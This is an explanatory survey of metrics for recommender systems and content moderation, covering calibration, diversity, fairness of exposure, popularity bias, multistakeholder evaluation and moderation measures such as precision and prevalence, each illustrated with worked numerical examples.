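Knowing more about individual films may not stop a recommender from showing only dramas to a user who chooses dramas 70% of the time and comedies 30%. Steck estimated from a large set of film ratings that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. But this user is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to choose a drama as a comedy. The tenth-ranked drama is therefore slightly more likely to be played than the top comedy, and the ten most likely films are all dramas.

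Steck measures miscalibration by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the user's history and the list:

KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is a genre's share of the history, q is its share of the list, and the sum runs over all genres. A perfectly calibrated list scores 0. If the list is all drama, q is 0 for comedy and the comedy term becomes infinite. Any list that lacks a genre the user has watched even once therefore gets an infinite score, and one such user makes the average over all users infinite.

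Smoothing solves this by mixing a little of the history into the list, usually with a weight of 0.01. For the all-drama list, drama's share becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.997, and comedy's becomes 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. The divergence is then

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.003) = −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The war-film list, with six dramas and two comedies, scores 0.23.

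The figure of 1.13 depends heavily on the smoothing weight. With a weight of 0.001, the same all-drama list would score 1.82, so scores are comparable only if they use the same weight. KL divergence is also very sensitive to small interests, which Steck considers an advantage. It penalizes giving 1% of the list to a genre that makes up 2% of the history about 20 times as much as giving 49% to one that makes up 50%.

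To calibrate a list, a platform usually re-ranks the candidates that its model scored highest, often the top 100. It adds one film at a time, each time picking the one that gives the best total of

(1 − λ) × predicted relevance − λ × KL,

where λ sets how much calibration matters. The method isn't limited to genres. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) applies it to the mix of music, podcasts and audiobooks on a home page.

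Calibration assumes that a user's past behavior reflects what they want now. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, notes that old preferences may no longer apply, and that calibration can reduce diversity for someone with a narrow history. For a user who has watched only dramas, a list of ten dramas gets a perfect score. Steck suggests adding a small share of every genre to the target so that such users can see other genres, but someone has to decide how large that share should be.

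### Normative diversity in news

The usual measures of variety can be nearly useless for news. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) computed intra-list diversity (ILD) from the words in Microsoft News articles. All four neural recommenders they tested scored between 0.98 and 0.99, because most pairs of articles have few words in common. A list can score this high even if its articles quote only one political party.

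*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls measures like ILD descriptive and contrasts them with normative diversity, which ties variety to a social goal such as giving readers a range of opinions. The goal depends on what one thinks the news is for. RADio, a framework first published in 2022, builds on five measures from *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) and links them to models of democracy. Each measure compares two distributions, and the target values differ by model. A dash means the model sets no target.

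| Measure | What it compares | Liberal | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics and reading difficulty in the list and in the reader's history | low divergence | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events in two readers' lists | high divergence | low divergence | – |
| Activation | Emotional tone of the list and of all available articles | – | low divergence | high divergence |
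| Representation | Viewpoints in the list and in all available articles | – | equal shares | inverse shares |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority voices in the list and in all available articles | – | – | high divergence |

In the liberal model, people know best what they need, so a football fan should get plenty of football even if other readers see entirely different news. In the deliberative model, citizens need to debate the same issues calmly, so they should see the same events covered in a neutral tone, with equal space for each side. In the critical model, news should challenge existing injustices, favouring emotional articles and voices that the media usually neglect. RADio also includes a participatory model, in which viewpoints appear roughly in proportion to their place in society.

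Suppose 60% of the available political articles are about party A, 30% about party B and 10% about party C. A participatory list of ten articles would have six on A, three on B and one on C. A deliberative list would have three or four on each party, and a critical list might have one on A, two on B and seven on C. A liberal list would depend on the reader and might contain no politics. We could not rank these four lists by a single diversity score without choosing between the models of democracy behind them.

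Vrijenhoek and colleagues replace KL with the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it gives the same result in both directions and stays between 0 and 1. The all-drama list from the calibration example would score 0.41 on this measure. They also discount lower positions more steeply than nDCG does, with a weight of 1/rank. With these weights, the war-film list counts as 80% drama instead of 60%, which is closer to what a user who stops early would see.

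One weakness of divergence is that it measures how far a list is from the supply of articles but not in which direction. Ignoring rank, the critical list above has a divergence of 0.58 from the supply, and a list with ten articles on party A, the largest party, has a divergence of 0.49. An editor who looked only for high divergence could easily give the dominant party even more space. Measuring the list's distance from the distribution the editor wants would be safer.

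The test on Microsoft News had a similar problem. A random selection of articles had the highest divergence on every measure, so by the critical model's targets it beat every trained recommender. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't take this as a reason to recommend news at random. They acknowledge that their labels were also crude. For example, they counted a person in an article as a minority voice if the person had no Wikipedia page.

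### Diversity offered, consumed and perceived

All of these measures describe the diversity a system offers. The items users choose from the list may have a different mix (diversity consumed), and users may find the list more or less varied than its score indicates (diversity perceived).

In the Microsoft News data, people don't always click on topics in proportion to how often they are shown. On one day, sport made up 16.3% of the articles shown but 24.6% of clicks, while finance made up 6.9% of the articles shown but 3.5% of clicks. An editor who adds finance articles to the page therefore can't assume that people will read them. LSTUR, a recommender trained to predict clicks, gave sport 27.5% of the top five places. Over six other days, sport's shares were closer, at 11.6% of the articles shown and 12.5% of clicks.

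*Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations* (Jesse, Bauer and Jannach, 2022) reports four studies of perceived diversity, with 531 participants in total. In the larger of the two film studies, 223 people each rated the diversity of three lists of seven films on a five-point scale. The researchers also computed the average similarity between the films in each list, the reverse of ILD, from patterns in other users' ratings. The correlation between computed similarity and perceived diversity was −0.39, which has the expected sign but leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

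The measure was good at identifying monotonous lists. A list of Batman films had the highest computed similarity and an average diversity rating of 2.4, and the next most similar list was rated 3.2. The measure was little help in distinguishing the other seven lists. Six had the same computed similarity, 0.41, but their ratings ranged from 3.75 to 4.14, and the list with the lowest similarity was rated 4.05. Some of these differences may be noise. A reported rise in ILD from 0.59 to 0.63 therefore doesn't show that anyone would notice a change. Jesse and colleagues conclude that the measure can work well, but that researchers should check each version against people's judgments before relying on it.

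A new system might also change the variety of what users choose without changing how varied its recommendations seem to them, or vice versa. For this reason, *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026), a study of a film chatbot, measured the variety of the films users selected and separately asked them how varied the recommendations seemed.

### Does diversity cost accuracy?

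Researchers commonly assume that more diversity means less accuracy. For re-ranking, this is partly true by construction. If a model has already picked the ten films with the highest predicted chance of a click, replacing one of them must lower the predicted total. Actual clicks may not fall, because the predictions can be wrong and because most models score each film without considering the rest of the list. A comedy may get more clicks in a list of mostly dramas than among nine other comedies.

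A recent test at Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper, found that clicks and diversity can improve together. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to two versions of the mobile front page for 34 days. One version ranked articles the same way for everyone, by popularity, recency and past click-through rate. In the other, each reader's predicted interest made up 20% of the score. Editors still placed the top four articles and a few others by hand.

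The personalised group clicked on 60% of the articles they saw, compared with 52% in the control group. Almost all of this difference came from less scrolling. The number of clicks was nearly the same (339,000 and 336,000), but the personalised group had 12% fewer impressions. Both click rates are a little too high because the analysis left out articles that nobody clicked. In the personalised group, the articles shown and read were also spread more evenly across the newspaper's sections. Based on these results, Aftenposten adopted the personalised version.

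This doesn't show that diversity can always be increased without a trade-off. The control group saw a front page dominated by popular articles, so personalisation had room to improve both outcomes. Jannach cites a music streaming site where the recommender instead reduced the variety of what people listened to.

A smaller test comes closer to the usual question of what happens when a platform diversifies an already personalised list. *FedFlex* (2025) tested film and series recommendations and found that re-ranking for diversity lowered click-through rate and nDCG for both algorithms. Intra-list diversity rose slightly for one algorithm and stayed the same for the other, although the re-ranked lists introduced new genres. Most participants had no clear preference between the original and re-ranked lists.

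*Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a click-through rate of 65.4% for standard recommendations and a rate 3.3 percentage points lower for a diversity mode. Users switched between the modes themselves, so the gap may partly reflect who chose the diversity mode or when they chose it. For example, someone who turns it on may be browsing with no particular film in mind and would have clicked less anyway.

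Re-ranking therefore seems to reduce clicks modestly, and users may still prefer the more varied list, as they did in the 2005 experiment by McNee and colleagues.

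## How exposure is divided among items and creators

A musician, a landlord or a job applicant may earn more or less depending on how often a platform shows them and how high it ranks them. Researchers therefore measure how a system divides exposure, the attention an item can expect from its ranks and its number of impressions.

### From rank to exposure

Most of this research estimates exposure with the position discount from nDCG, which gives first place a weight of 1 and second place 0.63. Suppose a website lists two plumbers, and 51% of the customers who search would find plumber A suitable while 49% would find plumber B suitable. Their relevance is then 0.51 and 0.49. If the site always lists A first, A gets 1/1.63 = 61% of the exposure and B gets 39%, even though their relevance differs by only two percentage points.

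No fixed order can avoid this, but the site can vary the order at random. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure under a randomised ranking as an average over the ranks it might get:

expected exposure = Σ P(item is at rank j) × discount(j)

If the site lists A first with probability p, A's expected exposure is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.63. Exposure is proportional to relevance when A gets 51% of the 1.63 total, or 0.83, so p has to be about 0.54.

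| | A's share of exposure | B's share of exposure | Expected DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 61% | 39% | 0.819 |
| A first in 54% of requests | 51% | 49% | 0.816 |
| A first in half of requests | 50% | 50% | 0.815 |

Customers lose almost nothing, since the expected discounted cumulative gain (DCG) falls by only 0.4%.

Singh and Joachims give a similar example with six job applicants. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by relevance puts all the men on top. The women are on average 4% less relevant, but by the discount formula they get 45% less exposure. (The paper says 30%, which is roughly the gap between the groups' shares of 64% and 36%.)

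These figures depend on the discount. If second place got half as much attention as first, plumber A would get 67% of the exposure by always being first. On a site that shows only one result, A would get all the exposure. Platforms can estimate the real weights by swapping results at random, as they do to correct clicks for position bias, but attention doesn't depend only on rank. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022), by Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter, showed that randomising the order can make exposure less equal if retrieval fetches some creators much more often than others.

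### Equal shares and deserved shares

The simplest fairness criterion is equal exposure, either for every item or, on average, for every group of items. It reduces ranking quality only slightly when the candidates are about equally relevant. In a version of the job example with nearly equal relevance scores, giving men and women equal exposure lowered DCG from 3.819 to 3.803. But the criterion ignores relevance, so it would still require equal exposure if the men's scores were about 0.8 and the women's about 0.02, and DCG would fall by more than a fifth.

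Giving items exposure in proportion to their merit, usually measured by relevance, avoids this problem but isn't always possible. If plumber A had relevance 0.9 and plumber B had 0.1, A would deserve 90% of the exposure, but a list of two can give A at most 61%. To reach 90%, the site would have to leave B out of many lists.

The division also depends on whether exposure or its results, such as clicks, should be proportional to merit. In a simple model, an item's clicks equal its exposure times its relevance. Suppose two plumbers have relevance 0.6 and 0.4 and get exposure in that proportion. Their clicks are then in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16, so the more relevant plumber gets 69% of the clicks with 60% of the relevance. To make clicks proportional to relevance, the site would have to give both plumbers equal exposure. Singh and Joachims doubt that this rule makes sense for individual items,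 because it amounts to ranking them at random.

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) proposes amortised fairness, a form of proportional exposure in which each item's total attention over many requests is proportional to its total relevance. Unfairness is the sum of the absolute differences between each item's total attention and total relevance, with both scaled so that each request divides one unit of each among the items. After 100 requests with plumber A always first, A has 61.3 units of attention for 51 units of relevance, and B has 38.7 for 49. Unfairness is 10.3 + 10.3 = 20.6, and it grows with every further request that lists A first. If the site had listed A first 54 times and B first 46 times, unfairness would be about 0.2.

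Their algorithm keeps a running total of the attention each item is owed. At each request, it reorders the list to reduce total unfairness, as long as the new list keeps a minimum share of the original list's DCG. With a minimum of 95%, the site could list B first whenever B had fallen behind, because the swapped list keeps 99% of the DCG. With random ordering, exposure depends more on luck. A plumber who should be first in 46% of requests has about a 9% chance of being first in two or fewer of the next ten.

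Amortised fairness can take many searches to achieve. Biega and colleagues simulated searches for Airbnb flats, using guest ratings as relevance and assuming that all attention goes to the top result. Most ratings were high and similar, so fairness required giving nearly every flat a turn at the top. In Boston, which had 3,944 listings, unfairness came close to zero only about once every 3,944 searches. When relevance fell steeply from one rank to the next, even a minimum ranking quality of 50% prevented any reordering.

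Adding up exposure also treats all attention as interchangeable. *What's in a Query* (2025) compares totals across different queries, so a plumber who lost exposure to people planning a new bathroom could make it up with exposure to people with a blocked sink. The plumber might still lose income, even though total exposure stayed the same.

Diaz and colleagues developed a score for randomised rankings based on expected exposure. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) describes one component of this score, the average squared difference between each item's expected exposure and what it would get in a random order. With the logarithmic discount, this component is 0.034 for the site that always lists plumber A first and 0.0003 for the site that does so 54% of the time. It measures only distance from equal exposure, so judging whether exposure reflects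 merit also requires comparing exposure with relevance.

### Coverage, concentration and popularity

With millions of items, researchers often leave relevance aside and describe how a system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue. Suppose a music service recommends two songs to each of five users:

| Song | Past plays | Times recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 |
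| 4 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

Catalogue coverage, the share of items that the system recommends at least once, is 4/5 = 0.8 here. It does not measure how often each song appears, so a service could reach full coverage by showing every obscure song once and filling all the other recommendation slots with hits.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, does take frequency into account. To compute it, researchers sort the n items from least to most recommended and let x_j be the number of recommendations for the j-th item:

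Gini = Σ (2j − n − 1) × x_j / (n × Σ x_j)

For the five songs, this is (−4×0 − 2×1 + 0×1 + 2×3 + 4×5)/(5 × 10) = 0.48. A score of 0 means all songs appear equally often, and higher scores mean more concentration. Replacing the counts with discounted exposure would also account for rank.

Unlike those two measures, average recommendation popularity depends on which songs get the attention, because it averages the past plays of the recommended songs. In the example, it is (5×100 + 3×50 + 20 + 20)/10 = 69 plays. Counting each recommended song only once would give 47.5, so a paper needs to state which version it uses.

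A high average may just mean that users like popular songs. Another approach considers only songs that users are known to like and measures whether the system recommends a larger share of the popular ones. Suppose the test data contain 80 plays of popular songs and 20 of unpopular ones, and the system recommends 40 of the popular plays and 2 of the unpopular plays to the right users. Recall is then 0.5 for popular songs and 0.1 for unpopular ones. A metric called PopREO divides the standard deviation of the groups' recall by its mean, which gives 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 here and would give 0 if recall were equal. Selection bias affects this metric as well.

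### Fairness scores that cannot be taken at face value

Rampisela's doctoral thesis examines eight measures of how evenly a system treats individual items and finds limitations in all of them. Some can't be computed in ordinary cases. Entropy, for example, requires the logarithm of each item's share of recommendations, which is undefined for song 5 because its share is zero. In tests with six datasets and seven recommenders, the original entropy formula never produced a number because every recommender left some items out.

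Other measures have a misleading scale. In theory, the Gini index goes up to 1, but reaching 1 would require the music service to recommend the same song twice to the same user. The most unequal lists it could produce would give everyone songs 1 and 2, for a Gini of 0.6, so a score of 0.48 is much closer to the worst case than it looks.

Rampisela's main correction rescales each measure so that the fairest achievable lists score at one end of the scale and the least fair at the other. The song service's Gini becomes 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. For entropy, she also leaves out items that the system never recommended. The rescaling matters most for small catalogues, such as insurance products. On Last.fm music data with about 2,800 items, it changed one recommender's Gini only from 0.781 to 0.775.

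Some measures have problems that can't be fixed this way. One counts an item as satisfied if it appears at least as often as it would under an equal split, rounded down. If 1,000 users get ten songs each from a catalogue of 100,000, an equal split is 0.1 appearances per song, which rounds down to zero. Every song then counts as satisfied, even if all users get the same ten. Another measure compares only the items that the system recommended, so it also scores these identical lists as perfectly fair.

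Scores from different measures are not comparable either. These are the original scores of a single recommender, MultiVAE, on the Last.fm data:

| Measure | Score | Fairest score in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Jain's index (evenness of recommendation counts) | 0.13 | 1 |
| Share of items satisfied | 0.23 | 1 |
| Coverage | 0.68 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0.78 | 0 |
| Squared distance from random exposure, over all users | 0.00002 | 0 |

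The same lists look very unfair by Jain's index, moderately fair by coverage and almost perfect by the last measure, partly because the measures respond differently to improvement. In an experiment with artificial data, Rampisela started by recommending the same ten items to nearly everyone, then gradually replaced them with items that nobody else had received. After nine of every ten items had been replaced, coverage was 0.9 but Jain's index was only about 0.01, because one item still appeared in every list.

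Despite this, most of the measures ranked the seven recommenders in a similar order. Kendall's tau between pairs of measures was at least 0.81 on MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, and at least 0.71 on the Last.fm data, excluding the measure that ignores unrecommended items. Rampisela therefore considers the original measures good enough for comparing systems, but recommends the corrected ones for judging how fair a single system is. Even a corrected score of 0.8 has no agreed meaning, and two corrected measures can still give very different numbers.

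The experiments also suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness varies a lot across datasets. On the Last.fm data, switching from the most accurate recommender to MultiVAE lowered nDCG by about 2% and raised coverage from 43% to 68%. On MovieLens, the same switch lowered nDCG by over 7% and barely changed the Gini index. Measures that combine fairness and relevance in one number were unreliable, and several stayed close to their fairest value regardless of the lists. Reporting accuracy and exposure separately makes the trade-off easier to see.

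### Who decides what an item deserves

Allocating exposure in proportion to merit requires a measure of merit. Biega and colleagues use the system's own relevance predictions, which they call the best available ground truth. If those predictions are biased, this criterion preserves the bias. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the men's small lead in the job example might exist only because 3% of employers are prejudiced, a problem their method doesn't address. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention instead when a platform suspects bias but can't confidently correct it, or when a list doesn't answer a query, such as a list of election candidates.

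Dividing exposure in proportion to a score requires a sensible zero point, even if the score is unbiased. Suppose two flats are rated 4.8 and 4.2 out of 5. If exposure is proportional to these ratings, the higher-rated flat should get 53% of it. But if guests regard a rating of 4 as barely acceptable, the platform might count only the part above 4, and that flat should then get 80%. It's impossible to tell from the ratings alone which division is right, and Biega and colleagues note that platforms with better information could convert ratings differently.

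Researchers also disagree about whether to compare individuals or groups. If every individual gets exposure in proportion to relevance, so does every group, but Singh and Joachims point out that a ranking can be fair to men and women as groups while exposure still drops steeply from one man to the next. Rampisela found an extreme case on the user side, where fairness means equally good recommendations for everyone. The Gini index of recommendation quality was only 0.037 between two hand-picked groups of users, but 0.446 across the individual users.

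Group measures have an advantage when the relevance scores are unfair to a group. If a hiring model underrates all women by the same amount, an individual criterion passes that error on, while equal exposure for men and women offsets it. Group comparisons are therefore worth reporting wherever discrimination is a concern. Outside auditors also use them to test whether feeds amplify some political parties more than others. Group measures can't replace individual ones, since a few members of each group could receive nearly all the exposure.

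Measuring exposure also requires deciding whether an "individual" is a song, an artist or a record label. Adding up relevance by label would entitle a label with a thousand songs to far more exposure than a singer with one. Biega and colleagues call the fairness of this a policy issue.

### When favouring popular items is a bias

Popularity bias is a system's tendency to favour items that are already popular, but researchers disagree about which baseline to measure it against. The music service's recommendations had an average popularity of 69 plays. Recommending all five songs equally often would give an average of 40, so by that standard the service strongly favours hits. Recommending them in proportion to past plays would give 67, so by that standard the service favours hits only slightly more than its listeners do.

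In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings of "popularity bias" in earlier work: recommending popular items at all, concentrating recommendations on few items, and recommending items that are more popular or more obscure than a particular user prefers. They favour the last, which is a form of calibration. A common measure is popularity lift, the relative difference between the average popularity of a user's recommendations and that of the items in their history. If the songs in a user's history average 30 plays and the recommended songs average 69, the lift is (69 − 30)/30 = 1.3, or 130%.

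Averages can hide a mismatch here too. If half the songs in someone's history are hits with 100 plays and half are obscure songs with 10, the average is 55. A list made up entirely of songs with 55 plays would have a lift of zero, even though this person listens to no songs of that popularity. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of popularity in the history with that in the recommendations.

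Matching users' tastes is probably the right standard for judging how well a system serves its users, but it does much less for creators. A new singer with no listeners appears in no user's history, so a service could match every user's taste for hits perfectly and never play the singer's songs. Past popularity is also an imperfect guide to quality, because it partly reflects what earlier systems showed. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the films in MovieLens have around 65% of the ratings, and that popular items also tend to get higher ratings. The popular films may be better, but the ratings alone can't show how much of their lead they would have kept if users had seen more of the others.

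Favouring certain items is more clearly a bias when a system has no evidence that anyone likes them. Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, studied models that recommend new products from their descriptions and pictures, before any customer has bought them. The models learned to predict that products resembling past bestsellers would also become bestsellers, and were often wrong. One model, choosing from 12,601 new electronics products, gave 50 of them 27.6% of the places in users' top 20 lists and left 1,326 out of every list.

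Meehan and Pauwels reduced the problem by making the products' vectors more similar in length, since longer vectors tend to rank a product higher for many users. For the same model, an evenness score based on the Gini index rose from 0.15 to 0.33, while nDCG fell by about 5%. On a dataset of short videos, the change made exposure more even and raised nDCG by about 2%, so some of the concentration there had not helped users.

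### Measuring for everyone affected

These disputes are partly about whose interests count. Multistakeholder evaluation measures a system separately for each group of people it affects. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) user*, illustrate it with an imaginary music streaming service:

| Who is affected | Some of their goals | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
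| Artists and songwriters | Income, recognition | Royalties, exposure, playlist inclusion |
| Record labels | Income, planning new releases | Revenue, exposure, consumption trends |
| Streaming service | Income, loyal customers | Revenue, customer retention |
| Listeners | Enjoyment, wellbeing | Ratings, reviews, music knowledge |
| Concert venues | Income, planning their schedule | Ticket sales, feedback from concertgoers |

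Some people affected by a music service's recommendations never use the service. Songwriters earn royalties when listeners play someone else's recording of their song, and a venue may sell more tickets because the service recommended a band that plays there.

Suppose a music service moves some exposure from stars to lesser-known artists. Listeners' ratings may stay the same while the lesser-known artists earn more, but a label that depends on one star could lose money. The change might also help a small venue and hurt a stadium. An evaluation based only on listeners would miss these effects. Averaging all the measures into a single score wouldn't help much, because whether the change looked good would depend on the weights. Reporting the results for each group side by side would at least show which groups lose.

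Burke and colleagues identify several obstacles to doing this. Platforms are often reluctant to discuss interests other than their users', and sharing detailed results with creators could help some of them game the ranking. Public datasets contain little or no information about anyone except users, so outside researchers can usually estimate an artist's exposure but not what the artist earned from it.

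## Measuring content moderation and filtering

Platforms also deliberately reduce the exposure of some items for breaking a rule. Moderation can fail by leaving up harmful items or taking down harmless ones, and most published metrics cover only one of these mistakes.

### From upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a video that offers illegal drugs for sale. A classifier, a model trained to recognise rule-breaking content, gives it a score. If the score is very high, the platform may remove the video automatically. A video with a middle score goes to a human reviewer. One with a low score stays up, and the platform may learn about it only from a user's report. The reviewer can remove the video, add a warning, demote it (lower its ranking so fewer people see it) or leave it alone. The uploader can appeal to the platform and, in the EU, also take the case to an independent dispute body.

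The metrics for these steps are easy to confuse, because they are percentages of different things:

| Step | Metric | Share of what | That does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recall | All violating items | The system catches |
| Detection | False-positive rate | All harmless items | The system flags |
| Detection | Proactive rate | Violating items the platform acted on | It found before any user reported them |
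| Removal or demotion | Precision | All items the platform acted on | Really broke a rule |
| Appeal | Appeal rate | All actions | Users appeal |
| Appeal | Overturn rate | All appeals decided | The platform or dispute body reverses |
| Viewing | Prevalence | All views | Land on violating items |

A platform can calculate precision, proactive rate and appeal figures from the items it acted on. Recall and prevalence also depend on violating items it missed, which it has to look for, usually by labelling a random sample.

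### Why most flags can be wrong

Violations are rare, so even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose users upload one million posts, of which 0.1% break a rule. A classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Precision is 900/10,890, or about 8%. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, is 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.9% that a classifier would get by never flagging anything.

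To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the classifier could flag at most 100 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Platforms can instead automatically remove only the posts with very high scores and send the other flagged posts to human reviewers. If reviewers check all 10,890 flagged posts and correctly judge 95% of the violations and 95% of the harmless posts, they confirm 855 violations and wrongly confirm about 500 harmless posts. Precision rises to only 63%, and recall falls to 85.5%.

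The remaining mistakes look more or less serious depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram were wrong, and that these made up less than 0.1% of all content produced. Even a share that small can include many posts, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, and Meta counted hundreds of billions of posts in that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

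Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the content it acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). This measures how consistently Meta applies its own rules, but not whether those rules are sensible.

### Prevalence and the violative view rate

A violating post does more harm if a million people see it than if nobody does. Prevalence therefore counts views. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest computes it each day:

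prevalence = Σ (views × violating) / Σ views

Here "violating" is 1 if an item breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all items that anyone saw that day. Suppose a platform has 100 million views and 1,000 violating posts. One of these posts gets 99,001 views, and the other 999 get one each. Prevalence is 100,000/100 million = 0.1%. If the platform had caught those 999 posts before anyone saw them, it would have stopped 99.9% of the violating posts but only about 1% of the violating views.

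YouTube reports a violative view rate, the estimated share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. To estimate it, YouTube samples views and sends the videos to reviewers. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives a worldwide rate of 0.10–0.12% for the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14–0.15% for the second.

Estimating such small shares takes a lot of labels. In a random sample of 10,000 views with a true prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would find about ten violating views. The 95% margin of error is

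1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000) = 0.0006,

or about 0.06 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. A platform could cut prevalence by a third and not notice. An interval as narrow as 0.14–0.15% would need about 2.2 million randomly sampled views.

Pinterest needs fewer labels because it samples items more often if they have many views and a high risk score from a classifier. It then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as in off-policy evaluation. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a tenth of all views have high risk scores and contain 90% of the violating views. If reviewers label 5,000 views from this group and 5,000 from the rest, and the platform weights each group by its true share of views, the margin of error falls from 0.06 to about 0.04 percentage points. If the risk scores become less accurate, the margin widens but the estimate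 stays unbiased. In three policy areas at Pinterest, using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.4.

### Errors in the measurement itself

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. On items that policy experts had already labelled, the model did about as well as human reviewers. But when violations are rare, small errors can greatly distort the prevalence estimate. If true prevalence is 0.1%, and the model correctly labels 90% of violating views but wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless views as violating, the estimate will be 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure.

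Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

(measured prevalence − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%

The correction works only if the platform knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.15%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.04%. Pinterest usually leaves the estimate uncorrected and monitors the model's errors instead.

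Changes in labelling can also look like changes in what people see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples. Changing the rules has a similar effect. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that the violative view rate will rise if YouTube bans a new type of content, and the rate would presumably fall if YouTube lifted a ban.

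On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that caught content its older systems missed. This may well be right, but Meta had also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in the same reports, so part of the fall could come from a change in measurement. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used to estimate prevalence, any violation that both miss is counted as harmless. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules.

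Prevalence is an average, so even a perfect estimate doesn't show how violations are distributed across users. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every user sees a violation in one of every 1,000 views, or that 1% of users see violations in a tenth of their views while the other 99% see none. Prevalence also gives a view of mild nudity the same weight as a view of a murder, unless the platform reports each rule separately.

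### Disagreement between reviewers and between languages

All these metrics depend on someone deciding which items break the rules, and reviewers often disagree about borderline cases. Simple agreement rates hide this disagreement. Suppose two reviewers each flag 100 of 10,000 posts, but only 40 posts are on both lists. They agree on 98.8% of all posts, because they both pass 9,840 of them. Yet they disagree on 120 of the 160 posts that either of them flagged, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.39.

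When Meta measures precision, it may have two people label an item and ask a third to break a tie. If each person is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final label is right about 97% of the time. Extra reviewers help less when the rule is unclear, because they tend to make the same mistakes or there may be no right answer. Publishing how often the first two reviewers disagreed would show how much of the error rate comes from unclear rules.

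Accuracy also differs between languages. Google had people check random samples of user contributions to Google Maps in the first half of 2025, and treated their judgments as correct. Its automated decisions were right 88% of the time overall:

| Language | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 94% | 89–97% |
| English | 93% | 87–96% |
| French | 88% | 81–92% |
| Irish | 76% | 69–83% |
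| Maltese | 72% | 64–79% |

The intervals for English and French overlap a good deal, so the gap between them may be due to chance. The gap between English and Maltese is too large to be due to chance. A platform could have high overall accuracy and still misjudge many Maltese posts, because they are a small share of all posts.

### Removals, proactive rates and appeals

Platforms often publish the number of items they removed, but a rise in removals can be a good or bad sign. There may be more violating posts, the platform may be catching a larger share of them, or it may be making more mistakes, since wrong removals also count toward the total. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives at Meta.

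The proactive rate is also misleading, because it leaves out violations that nobody finds. Suppose a platform finds 970 violating posts itself, users report another 30, and nobody notices a further 9,000. The proactive rate is 97%, but the platform has caught only a tenth of the violations. It could even raise the rate by making the report button harder to find. Facebook (2021) acknowledged, when its proactive rate for hate speech was over 97%, that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Companies still publish such figures. Meta reported that it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but this doesn't measure how many scam ads it never removed.

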